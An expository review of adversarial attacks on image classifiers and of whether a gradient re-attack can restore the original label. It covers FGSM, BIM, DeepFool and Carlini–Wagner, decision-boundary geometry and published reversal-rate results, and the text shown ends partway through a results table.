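# Whether adversarial examples can be reversed, and what that shows about the features they exploit

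## What it means to reverse an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would move a photograph into a chosen wrong class, and they got AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" even though each looked much the same as before. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hard to read but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

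If a small change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it, a small change back might restore the correct label. This would be useful for a car that misreads an altered stop sign, because detecting the tampering doesn't identify the sign as a stop sign. How a perturbation can be removed might also show what it did to the image. It may have added a faint pattern that the classifier responds to and people overlook, or damaged prominent features, such as an outline, that the classifier mainly relies on.

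### Classifiers, gradients and size limits

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits, written Z(x), into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities or confidences. The label C(x) is the class with the largest number. This notation comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and the decision boundary is the surface in that space where the label changes.

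The loss measures how wrong the classifier is about a given label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single label is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A confidence of 57.7% in label y gives a loss of 0.55, and a confidence of 1% gives 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which measures how the loss changes as the pixels change. The gradient has one number per pixel value, and a positive number means that brightening that pixel raises the loss on y. The gradient depends on both the chosen label and the image at which it is computed, and most of the confusion about "reversing the gradient" comes from leaving one of these unstated.

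Attackers usually keep the perturbation δ within a size limit, commonly measured by the L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Shifting every value by one brightness level out of 255 gives an L∞ size of 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.5, whereas changing a single value across its full range, from 0 to 1, gives a size of 1 on both. Carlini and Wagner do not say which norm is better and regard neither as a perfect measure of what people see.

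### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here y is the correct label. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down. If the loss is close to linear around x, no other change within that L∞ limit raises it more. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this near-linearity was why adversarial examples exist, an explanation that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step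 with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, it labels the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

FGSM doesn't check whether the label has changed, so its step can fall short of the decision boundary or land far past it. The distance past the boundary is the overshoot. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

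The basic iterative method, BIM, takes many small steps where FGSM takes a single large one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from the original image and repeat

$$x'_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_n, y))\}$$

where α is the size of each small step and the clipping pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original. Because each step uses a fresh gradient, the path can bend as the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent, PGD, is nearly the same thing. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents it as multi-step FGSM with a projection back into the permitted region. In practice PGD tends to begin from a random point near the original. Both methods, in this basic form, go on climbing for a set number of steps even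 after the label has flipped.

DeepFool does the opposite and looks for the shortest way out. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with the case of a linear two-class classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, whose label is the sign of f. The shortest route to the boundary runs perpendicular to it, and the perturbation is exactly

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$$

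Real networks aren't linear, so DeepFool approximates the network as linear, takes a step, recomputes the approximation, and repeats until the label changes. This process can converge to a point on the decision boundary, so DeepFool then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the image slightly past it. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm 0.19% as large as the image's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, even though FGSM used the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images.

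The Carlini–Wagner attack also minimises the perturbation, but through optimisation. For a chosen wrong label t it searches for the δ that minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term penalises the size of the perturbation. The second penalises any class whose logit exceeds the target's, and a binary search finds the smallest weight c that still produces the wrong label. κ sets how far the target's logit should lead the others. With κ = 0, the objective doesn't reward going past the boundary, while a higher κ produces a more confident mistake but usually requires a larger perturbation. An experimenter can therefore use κ to control more or less directly how far the example goes past the boundary.

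The formula with t describes a targeted attack, which seeks a particular wrong label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. FGSM as written above is untargeted, because it only raises the loss on the correct label. The targeted version lowers the loss on t, so the plus sign becomes a minus and t replaces y. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network rated least likely, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) found evidence of this in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, where they attacked a ResNet-50 network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The wrong label was the class originally ranked second 65.79% of the time after a DeepFool attack, and 41.10% of the time after untargeted FGSM. So an untargeted attack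 often just swaps two labels that were already close competitors, while a targeted one may produce a much less related label.

### Four operations that share a name

Writers use "reversal" to mean at least four things. Here x is the original image, x′ = x + δ is the adversarial example, and y is the true label.

| Operation | Starts from | Result | What it must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | x′ | x′ − δ | the exact perturbation |
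| Re-attack | x′ | x′ + ε·sign(∇J(x′, C(x′))) | the classifier's gradients, and that the input is adversarial |
| Step towards the true label | x′ | x′ − ε·sign(∇J(x′, y)) | the classifier's gradients and the true label |
| Step from the clean image | x | x − ε·sign(∇J(x, y)) | the classifier's gradients, the true label and the unaltered image |

Subtracting a known perturbation δ from an adversarial example always returns the original image, which the classifier labelled correctly. This shows nothing about the features δ exploits, because subtraction would also recover the original if δ were random noise or the difference between two unrelated images. Estimating an unknown δ from the adversarial image alone is harder, and Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) address that problem in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*. They warn that a denoiser designed only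 to match the original pixels can do that well and still fail to preserve what made the perturbation change the class.

A re-attack uses much less information. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) take the classifier's current label, which they assume to be wrong, and move the image to raise the loss on that label until the label changes. The step has a plus sign, like the original attack, and it counts as a reversal only because the loss now uses the wrong label. They rely on a separate detector to establish that the input is adversarial, because the same procedure would push a clean image out of its correct class. But the calculation never uses the true label. On ImageNet, only one of the 999 other labels is correct, so it is informative if the image returns to that one.

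The reversal rate is the share of adversarial examples that get their original label back. Kurakin and colleagues earlier defined a similar measure, the "destruction rate", as the share of adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation such as printing the image and photographing the print. Printing and photographing an image uses no gradients, so a label can return without anyone aiming for it.

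With two classes, stepping towards the true label is the same operation as the re-attack. The two probabilities add up to 1, so lowering confidence in the wrong label raises confidence in the right one. The loss gradients for the two labels therefore have opposite signs at every pixel. The re-attack adds the sign of its gradient, while the step towards the true label subtracts the sign of its own, so both move the image the same way. With more classes the two operations can differ, because a re-attack that lowers confidence in "gibbon" might raise confidence in "lemur" instead of "panda", whereas a step towards the true label is always chosen to raise confidence in "panda".

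Perturbing the image towards its true label makes reversal more reliable but much weaker as evidence. This is a targeted attack with the correct answer as its target, and Carlini and Wagner found that their targeted attacks succeeded on every image they tried. If an image can be driven to nearly any label, driving it to the true one reveals little about what the first attack did. The method is also impractical in deployment. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) points out that a defender can't minimise the loss the attacker maximised, because nobody knows the true label. Its defence instead restores structure in the image that can be measured without a label. The label is available during training, so *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses it to compute the FGSM direction and trains extra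 bias terms inside the network in the opposite direction.

The method in the last row of the table starts from a clean image, which the classifier may already get right, and makes the classifier more confident. It involves no adversarial example. It has to work for a small enough step, because to a first approximation the loss falls as much in one direction as it rises in the other. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses this to design objects that vision systems recognise easily. *Brain-inspired reverse adversarial examples* (2019) goes further and describes attacks and reverse attacks as essentially symmetric. Its demonstration uses two rings of points in a plane, one inside the other, which no straight line can separate. A trained module shifts the points until a linear classifier can tell the rings apart, and running the module backwards shifts them the opposite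 way and makes classification worse. This is a fair picture of symmetry around a clean input, but it doesn't show whether a gradient computed at x′, after the attack, points back to the original image.

Two other uses of "reversible" can cause confusion. Li and colleagues call an attack reversible if one can guess the original class from the wrong class alone, without using the image, based on statistics about which labels the attack tends to swap. On handwritten digits under untargeted FGSM, their guesses were right 40.15% of the time, compared with 11.11% for picking at random among the other nine digits. In *Reversible Adversarial Examples* (2018), Liu, Hou and colleagues use the word for a data-hiding method in which the owner of a photograph stores the perturbation inside the altered file and later extracts and subtracts it.

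### Subtle features and key features

Suppose a perturbation too faint to see makes a classifier label an image of a panda as a gibbon. The perturbation may have exploited subtle patterns in the image, or it may have disrupted the key features that had led the classifier to label it a panda.

A subtle feature is a pattern that predicts the label in real data but that a tiny perturbation can flip. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formally define such patterns, call them non-robust features, and describe them as "highly predictive, yet brittle". On this account, the classifier has learned a real but faint pattern in photographs of gibbons that people don't notice, and the attack adds that pattern to the photograph of the panda. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) similarly describes attacks as injecting other classes'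 non-robust features, but then questions whether those features are really useful.

A key feature is a prominent pattern, such as an object's contour, on which the classification mainly rests. An attack could disrupt one without erasing it. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports perturbations that look like inverted copies of features in the image. When added to the image, they lower the contrast of the parts that support the correct class. The paper calls this the "masking effect" and finds it mostly in untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks more often show a "generation effect", in which the perturbation contains recognisable traits of another class. The generation effect doesn't fully fit either explanation, because the attack adds evidence for a wrong class, as in the subtle-feature account, but the added features are visible to people.

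The word "feature" causes some of the awkwardness because it has at least three meanings in this literature. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature derives from a pattern in the data. The word can also mean something inside the network, which need not be a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activate a random direction in a layer resemble one another about as clearly as the images that most strongly activate a single unit. Finally, a feature can be something a person can name, like an ear or a stripe.

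The same attack can be classified differently depending on which of these meanings is used. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes the features inside a network from the patterns they respond to, and suggests that many fragile network features respond to small pieces of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Whiskers are part of the cat's visible shape, and a person can name them. An attack that flips the network's response to them with a tiny perturbation would therefore both exploit a subtle feature and disrupt part of a key feature.

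The two explanations also may not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" when their perturbations neither add nor remove features of the data. These come from blind spots in one particular set of trained weights.

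## Why a reversed gradient step can restore the class, and when it should fail

A two-class linear classifier, whose label is the sign of the score w·x + b, shows why a faint perturbation can change a label and why a gradient step can change it back. Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this case. If the classifier has n weights with average magnitude a, shifting every pixel by ε in the most damaging direction changes the score by ε·a·n. For a fixed ε, this change grows with the number of pixels, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

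### Two classes and a straight boundary

Suppose the classifier labels an image correctly with a positive margin m, and let S be the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. The loss on the correct label rises as the score falls, so FGSM subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one. The new score is m − εS, and the label flips once ε exceeds m/S. The L∞ distance from the image to the decision boundary is therefore m/S, and the attack overshoots the boundary by ε − m/S.

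The re-attack raises the loss on the label now predicted, which moves every pixel the opposite way. With a step of size η the score becomes

$$m - \varepsilon S + \eta S$$

and this is positive again when

$$\eta > \varepsilon - \frac{m}{S}$$

So the reverse step has to exceed the overshoot, which can be much smaller than the attack.

For example, an image with 1,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01 has S = 10. If the margin is m = 0.5, the boundary is 0.05 away. An attack with ε = 0.06 lowers the score to −0.1, and a reverse step of just over 0.01, about a sixth of the attack's size, restores the class. An attack with ε = 0.2 lowers the score to −1.5, and the reverse step has to be more than 0.15, about three quarters of the attack's size.

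A random step as large as the first attack would almost never restore the class. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the pixels' effects on the score mostly cancel, and the total change has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The attack left the score at −0.1, so a random step would have to raise it by about five standard deviations to bring it back to zero.

The gradient of a linear classifier points the same way everywhere, so a reverse step as large as the attack returns the original image exactly, as long as no pixel hits the limits of its range. A larger step makes the classifier more confident in the correct class. This holds whatever patterns the weights respond to. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier, which is linear, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The signs of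 the weights determined the perturbation, and they note that a person wouldn't readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Reversing it would still restore the correct class for every image that the attack had flipped.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, the gradient of the re-attack shows which class the image tends to move towards. Write z_j for the logit of class j, p_j for its probability, and t for the class now predicted. The loss on t is

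$$J(x, t) = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating this gives −∇z_t + Σ p_j∇z_j. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the result can be rearranged as

$$\nabla_x J(x, t) = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j \,(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_t)$$

Each term is the direction in which class j gains on class t fastest, weighted by p_j. The step therefore moves the input mostly toward the runner-up, which has the largest weight. It moves the input toward the true class only if that class is a strong runner-up.

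Suppose a classifier gives an altered photograph of a panda the probabilities 0.90 for gibbon, 0.08 for panda and 0.02 for lemur. Panda has 80% of the weight in the sum over the other classes. Its logit is also closer to gibbon's, trailing by ln(0.90/0.08) ≈ 2.4, compared with 3.8 for lemur. If the three logit gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, a small step along the loss gradient closes panda's gap 1.5 times as fast as lemur's, and the label goes back to panda. If the probabilities of panda and lemur are swapped, lemur has both advantages, and the re-attack changes the label from gibbon to lemur, which is also wrong.

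The rank of the true class doesn't alone determine whether a reversed step restores it, because some logits are more sensitive to the pixels than others. In the original example, if lemur's gradient were five times as long as the other two, lemur would overtake gibbon before panda did, despite starting third. The FGSM version of the step adds another distortion because it discards the size of each pixel's gradient.

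The formula also explains why untargeted attacks should often be reversible. The original attack raises the loss on the correct label y, so its gradient is the same sum with y in place of t, and it pushes the clean image toward the runner-up class. If only panda and gibbon have much probability, the attack moves along ∇z_gibbon − ∇z_panda and the re-attack along ∇z_panda − ∇z_gibbon. These directions are opposite if the logit gradients haven't changed between the two attacks.

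How far the attack goes also matters. At the boundary of the correct region, the correct class and the new class are tied for first place. An attack that stops just past this point, as DeepFool does, leaves the correct class as the runner-up. If untargeted PGD continues once gibbon dominates, each further step mainly raises gibbon's logit and lowers panda's, so panda can drop behind classes whose logits have hardly changed.

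Reversal can fail for a different reason after a targeted attack. To raise the probability of t, the attack pushes down each competing class roughly in proportion to its current probability. The true class starts as the strongest competitor, so the attack pushes it down towards the rest. By the end, several classes may be nearly tied for second place, and small differences between them decide which one the re-attack reaches. The image may also pass through a third class's region on its way to a distant target. A step back across the last boundary then returns it to that third class instead of the true one, even if the attack barely overshot.

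Morimoto and colleagues expect similar difficulties, for less formal reasons. They argue that re-attacks work because strong attacks use minimal perturbations, which leave the image close to a boundary. They expect re-attacks to work less well against targeted attacks on low-confidence classes, which need larger perturbations, and against black-box attacks, which don't use the classifier's gradients and can end far from the boundary.

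### Gradients that turn

The argument so far treats each logit as a linear function of the pixels, but real networks are only roughly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues offered some direct evidence that the approximation is good. They moved an image of a handwritten 4 in both directions along its FGSM line and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network, a type built from linear pieces. The logits changed in a conspicuously piecewise-linear way. Wrong labels held over wide ranges of ε, while the correct label held only in a narrow band around the original image. A reverse step can therefore also be so long that it passes through the correct region and into the region of another wrong label, which can't happen in the two-class linear case.

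*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested the assumption of linearity more strictly. Its algorithm, ExactLine, divides the line between two images into segments on which the network is exactly linear. The line from a test image to its FGSM example had many segments. For normally trained networks, it typically had more than a random line did, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of results. Neighbouring segments might still have nearly the same slope, so the paper also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found that they differed by more than 250% on average.

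That 250% difference is strong evidence against exact linearity, but it is weaker evidence about reversal, which depends on the gradient's direction rather than its length. A gradient that kept its direction and grew to three and a half times its length would also differ from the original by 250%. The loss gradient can grow like this even in a perfectly linear two-class classifier, because its length is proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. As p_y falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the gradient becomes nine times as long without changing direction. The usual way to compare directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

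Second derivatives determine how quickly the direction changes. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it records how the gradient changes as each pixel changes. After a small attack δ, the gradient is approximately g + Hδ, where g is the gradient at the original image. The part of Hδ that lies along g changes the gradient's length, and the perpendicular part turns it. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, express this for a step of size α in a direction v:

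$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\lVert h_{\perp g} \rVert^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where h_⊥g is the part of h perpendicular to g. Doubling a small step quadruples the misalignment, so a cosine of 0.98 falls to about 0.92. The gradient's own length is in the denominator, which means that a short gradient turns easily even where the loss surface bends only a little.

Teymourian and colleagues measure this cosine during adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples to resist them. Training on single-step attacks sometimes fails abruptly. The network still resists FGSM, but its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero. When this happened on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the cosine also collapsed towards zero. In one such network, accuracy fell sharply for FGSM steps of 2/255 but stayed high for steps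 of 6/255, so for many images a longer step in the attack direction gave the correct label when a shorter one did not. A reverse step of fixed size can't be expected to behave predictably in such a network. But this is a known training failure, and ordinary networks may be far less irregular.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, and recorded 3,000 runs of 20-step PGD with ε = 0.1. For the normally trained network, gradients at successive steps were moderately aligned at first and became less so as the attack went on. Most of these images had already changed label after a single update, so the alignment declined during later steps that were nearly all overshoot. A re-attack from the end of such a run therefore starts where the gradient is least stable. However, Durgule compares neighbouring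 steps, each of which moves a pixel by at most 0.025, so the gradient could turn more in total between the clean image and the final one.

Of Durgule's two adversarially trained networks, the more robust one had less steady gradients. At the first step, mean alignment was 0.758 for the network trained against attacks of size 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained against attacks of size 0.2. The second network was much more robust to the larger attack, with 68.24% accuracy compared with 8.35%. Durgule suggests, but didn't test, that training against larger attacks flattened the loss surface. This would fit the formula above, since a flat surface has short gradients and short gradients change direction easily. All of his results come from one small architecture and one dataset.

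These measurements compare gradients of the loss on the true label at two points, but the re-attack uses the loss on the wrong label, so they bear on reversal only indirectly. With two classes, the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions at any point, so alignment measured for one carries over to the other. With more classes, a third class can change the direction of the re-attack even if the direction of the true-label gradient stays the same.

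Even when the gradient has turned, the image can still leave the wrong class. The gradient at x′ is still locally the fastest way to raise the loss on t, though it may not lead back to x. How much this matters depends on step size. If a targeted attack follows the gradient of J(x, t) downhill in extremely small steps, without taking signs or clipping, then a re-attack that follows the same gradient uphill retraces the path exactly, however much the path bends, because the two directions are opposite at every point. For an untargeted attack, this holds only with two classes. In practice the retracing is imperfect, because paths that converge on the way down spread apart on the way back up, which makes small errors grow. Curvature should still harm one long reverse step much more than many short ones.

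### Curved boundaries and third classes

Much of the early evidence on boundary shape comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, which appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2018 as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, LeNet and NiN, found the nearest boundary point to each image, and measured how the boundary curved there in every direction. If F is the difference between the logits of the two classes that meet at the boundary, the curvature at a boundary point z in a direction v along the boundary is

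$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^{\top} H_F\, v}{\lVert v \rVert_2^2 \,\lVert \nabla F(z) \rVert_2}$$

where H_F is the Hessian of F. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few.

The boundary is flat in most directions, but attacks favour the curved ones, so this flatness is less reassuring for reversal. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 directions in which the boundary was strongly curved for many different images. On average, the part of a random perturbation inside this set had 0.25 of the perturbation's length, compared with 0.64 for adversarial perturbations on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN. In terms of squared length, around 40% of an adversarial perturbation lay in about 6.5% of the available dimensions. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues, however, that gradient attacks couldn't succeed as often as they do unless networks were approximately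 smooth near real images. This is compatible with the curvature results, because a gradient can be a good enough guide to get an image across the boundary and still turn enough on the way to spoil a long step back.

Fawzi and colleagues also found an asymmetry that they could use for defence. Near natural images, the average curvature of the boundary tended to be negative, so the boundary bows away from the image. An image just across the boundary should show positive curvature, because the boundary bows towards it. On both CIFAR-10 networks, the sign of the curvature separated original from perturbed images with at least 93% accuracy in each group, although the table with these figures labels the signs the opposite way from the text.

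They turned this into a detector for ImageNet classifiers. Computing every curvature of a large network is impractical, so the detector averages curvature over random directions. It measures at the input itself instead of searching for the boundary. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image as perturbed and returns the class whose boundary shows the highest positive curvature as the likely original. Against DeepFool perturbations, this recovered the correct label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. The method doesn't use a gradient step, but the result shows that the region around an adversarial example can contain enough information to identify the original class.

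Recovering the correct class may not require curvature. After a DeepFool attack, the correct class should nearly always have the second-highest logit, so simply choosing that class might work about as well. The method is also local. Detection on GoogLeNet got worse when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5.

Newer measurements support the main findings. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using a formula meant to correct errors in earlier estimates. Boundaries between a test image and an adversarial example were more curved than boundaries between two test images, and they curved more in adversarial directions than in random ones. Normally trained networks again tended towards negative curvature near natural images. Adversarial training made the boundaries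 flatter.

Paiton and colleagues also measured in how many directions a small perturbation could cross the boundary. For each test image, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. In the normally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only after about 50 such directions, and the boundary mostly stayed close between these directions too. They conclude that adversarial examples aren't isolated points and don't come from sharp spikes in the boundary. If an adversarial example sat in a tiny pocket surrounded by the correct class, a step in almost any direction would restore the label, but in a large region of the wrong class, the step has to go in the right direction.

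The nearby boundaries also lead to different classes. Paiton and colleagues measured the mix of wrong labels around each class by its entropy, which is zero if every nearby boundary leads to the same class. In the normally trained network, it ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for trucks. Adversarial training raised it for eight of the ten classes; for cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97. Adversarial training may therefore help reversal by straightening the boundaries but hinder it by bringing more third classes close. These measurements were made around clean images, and the mix could be different around an adversarial image, where a re-attack starts.

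### Predictions to test

The clearest prediction is that reversal should become less frequent as overshoot grows. Under the linear model, a re-attack of fixed size η fails on an image once ε exceeds η + m/S. Because margins differ between images, the success rate over many images would decline gradually. A re-attack that continues until the label changes has no such cut-off, but it can still fail because overshoot may have pushed the true class out of second place. A decline that remains under this procedure would therefore be evidence of competition from third classes.

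Reversal should also be less frequent when the attack targets a class that the network originally ranked low. Such targets usually need larger perturbations, so the comparison is fair only if every attack stops at the same distance past the boundary. An experimenter, who knows y, can compute a more direct predictor at the adversarial example. This is the ratio p_y/(1 − p_t), the true class's share of the weight in the re-attack's gradient. If the multi-class argument is right, this share should be a better predictor than the target's original rank of which images return to their original label.

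Comparing one long reverse step with many short ones that have the same total budget tests the effect of curvature. If the main obstacle is that the gradient changes direction along the path, the short steps should restore noticeably more labels, and their advantage should be largest for images where the re-attack direction at x′ is poorly aligned with −δ. If third classes are the main obstacle, short steps should help much less. Every version of the test also needs a random step of the same size, because if random noise restores a label too, its return is not evidence about the gradient.

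## Running the reversal test, and what it has found

Anyone with access to a classifier's gradients can run the reversal test. The procedure is:

1. Choose images that the classifier labels correctly, and attack each one.
2. Keep the images whose label the attack changed. For each, save the original label, the wrong label and the perturbation δ.
3. At the adversarial example x′, compute the gradient of the loss on the wrong label, which is the label the classifier now predicts.
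4. Move the image in the direction that raises this loss, until the predicted label changes or a step limit runs out.
5. Record whether the new label is the original one.

Images that stay in the wrong class or move to a third class count as failures in the reversal rate. It also helps to record the re-attack's total change, δ′. The length of δ′ roughly indicates how far x′ was from the boundary, and its cosine similarity to −δ shows how closely its direction matched the direction back to the original image.

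### Three versions of the re-attack

Morimoto and colleagues ran the test with FGSM, BIM and DeepFool as re-attacks. According to their text, the FGSM version computes the gradient once, at x′, then searches along a straight line, raising ε in 1,000 increments up to 1.0 and stopping when the label changes. The loop condition in their printed pseudocode would keep the search running after the label had changed, so a reimplementation should continue only while the label is still the wrong one and the step limit hasn't been reached.

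The BIM version recomputes the gradient after each small step and clips the image to stay within a fixed distance of x′.

DeepFool doesn't use the loss at all. For every class k other than the predicted class t, it estimates the distance to the boundary between them as

$$\frac{|z_k - z_t|}{\lVert \nabla z_k - \nabla z_t \rVert_2}$$

DeepFool then steps towards the class whose boundary is closest and repeats this up to 100 times. It can therefore step towards the third-ranked class if that class's boundary is closer than the runner-up's.

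### Five attacks against five re-attacks

Worzyk and Kramer (2018) ran an early version of the test in *Properties of adv−1*, where "adv−1" means an adversarial example of an adversarial example. They used five attacks, namely FGSM, BIM, Carlini–Wagner, JSMA and VATM. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes the few pixels that most increase a target class's probability. VATM, the virtual adversarial method, comes from a technique for training networks. Worzyk and Kramer made 1,000 adversarial images with each attack, then applied all five attacks to each image. They did this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though JSMA needed too much computation to run on ImageNet.

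Their reversal rates on MNIST were:

| Re-attack | BIM examples | Carlini–Wagner examples | FGSM examples | JSMA examples | VATM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 20.5% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 79.3% | 63.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 19.5% | 99.6% | 96.7% | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| FGSM | 22.1% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 74.2% | 68.9% |
| JSMA | 10.6% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| VATM | 5.0% | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.6% | 36.8% |

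Whether an adversarial example returned to its original class depended much more on the attack that made it than on whether the re-attack was FGSM, BIM or Carlini–Wagner. Nearly all examples made with Carlini–Wagner returned, compared with about a fifth of those made with BIM.

The JSMA re-attack restored about 11% of images whatever the original attack, probably because of how the software chooses targets. Worzyk and Kramer used CleverHans, a library of attacks, mostly with its default settings. If the user doesn't give JSMA a target, CleverHans picks one at random, and a random choice among the nine other digits would pick the original digit 11.1% of the time. The JSMA row is therefore an accidental control. It suggests that an image on the edge of its original class doesn't return there automatically, because a re-attack aimed at another class can take it elsewhere.

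Results on the larger datasets were similar for Carlini–Wagner examples. When Worzyk and Kramer re-attacked them with the same method, 97.7% reverted on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on ImageNet. BIM examples rarely reverted. Their reversal rate, averaged over all the re-attacks, was 15.5% on MNIST, 0.26% on CIFAR-10 and 0.91% on ImageNet. These averages include weak re-attacks, which lower the Carlini–Wagner average on MNIST to 72.8%. But no re-attack worked well on BIM examples, and the CIFAR-10 average is too low for any single re-attack to have worked well there.

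### Seven attacks in 2026

Morimoto and colleagues got very different results for BIM. They tested seven attacks on the same three datasets, with 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each attack on each dataset. They attacked small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and VGG-19 on ImageNet.

Two of the seven attacks don't use gradients. LocalSearch uses only the classifier's output probabilities and greedily changes a few pixels at a time until the label flips. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label, starts from a point the classifier already mislabels and moves towards the original image, staying close to the decision boundary.

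The table gives their results for untargeted attacks with BIM as the re-attack. Lengths are average L2 norms, and the cosine compares the re-attack with the exact reverse of the original perturbation.

| Dataset | Attack | Reversal rate | Attack length | Re-attack length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 99.8% | 4.344 | 0.0052 | 0.232 |
| MNIST | BIM | 99.9% | 2.487 | 0.0156 | 0.583 |
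| MNIST | DeepFool | 97.8% | 1.801 | 0.1845 | 0.359 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.398 | 0.0006 | 0.408 |
| MNIST | JSMA | 99.5% | 2.964 | 0.0089 | 0.204 |
| MNIST | LocalSearch | 93.7% | 7.147 | 0.1418 | 0.061 |
| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 100% | 1.591 | 0.0001 | 0.384 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 99.2% | 1.139 | 0.0046 | 0.451 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 100% | 0.270 | 0.0008 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 100% | 0.196 | 0.0047 | 0.479 |
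| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.157 | 0.0005 | 0.568 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 99.3% | 0.724 | 0.0064 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10 | LocalSearch | 91.1% | 5.756 | 0.0305 | 0.001 |
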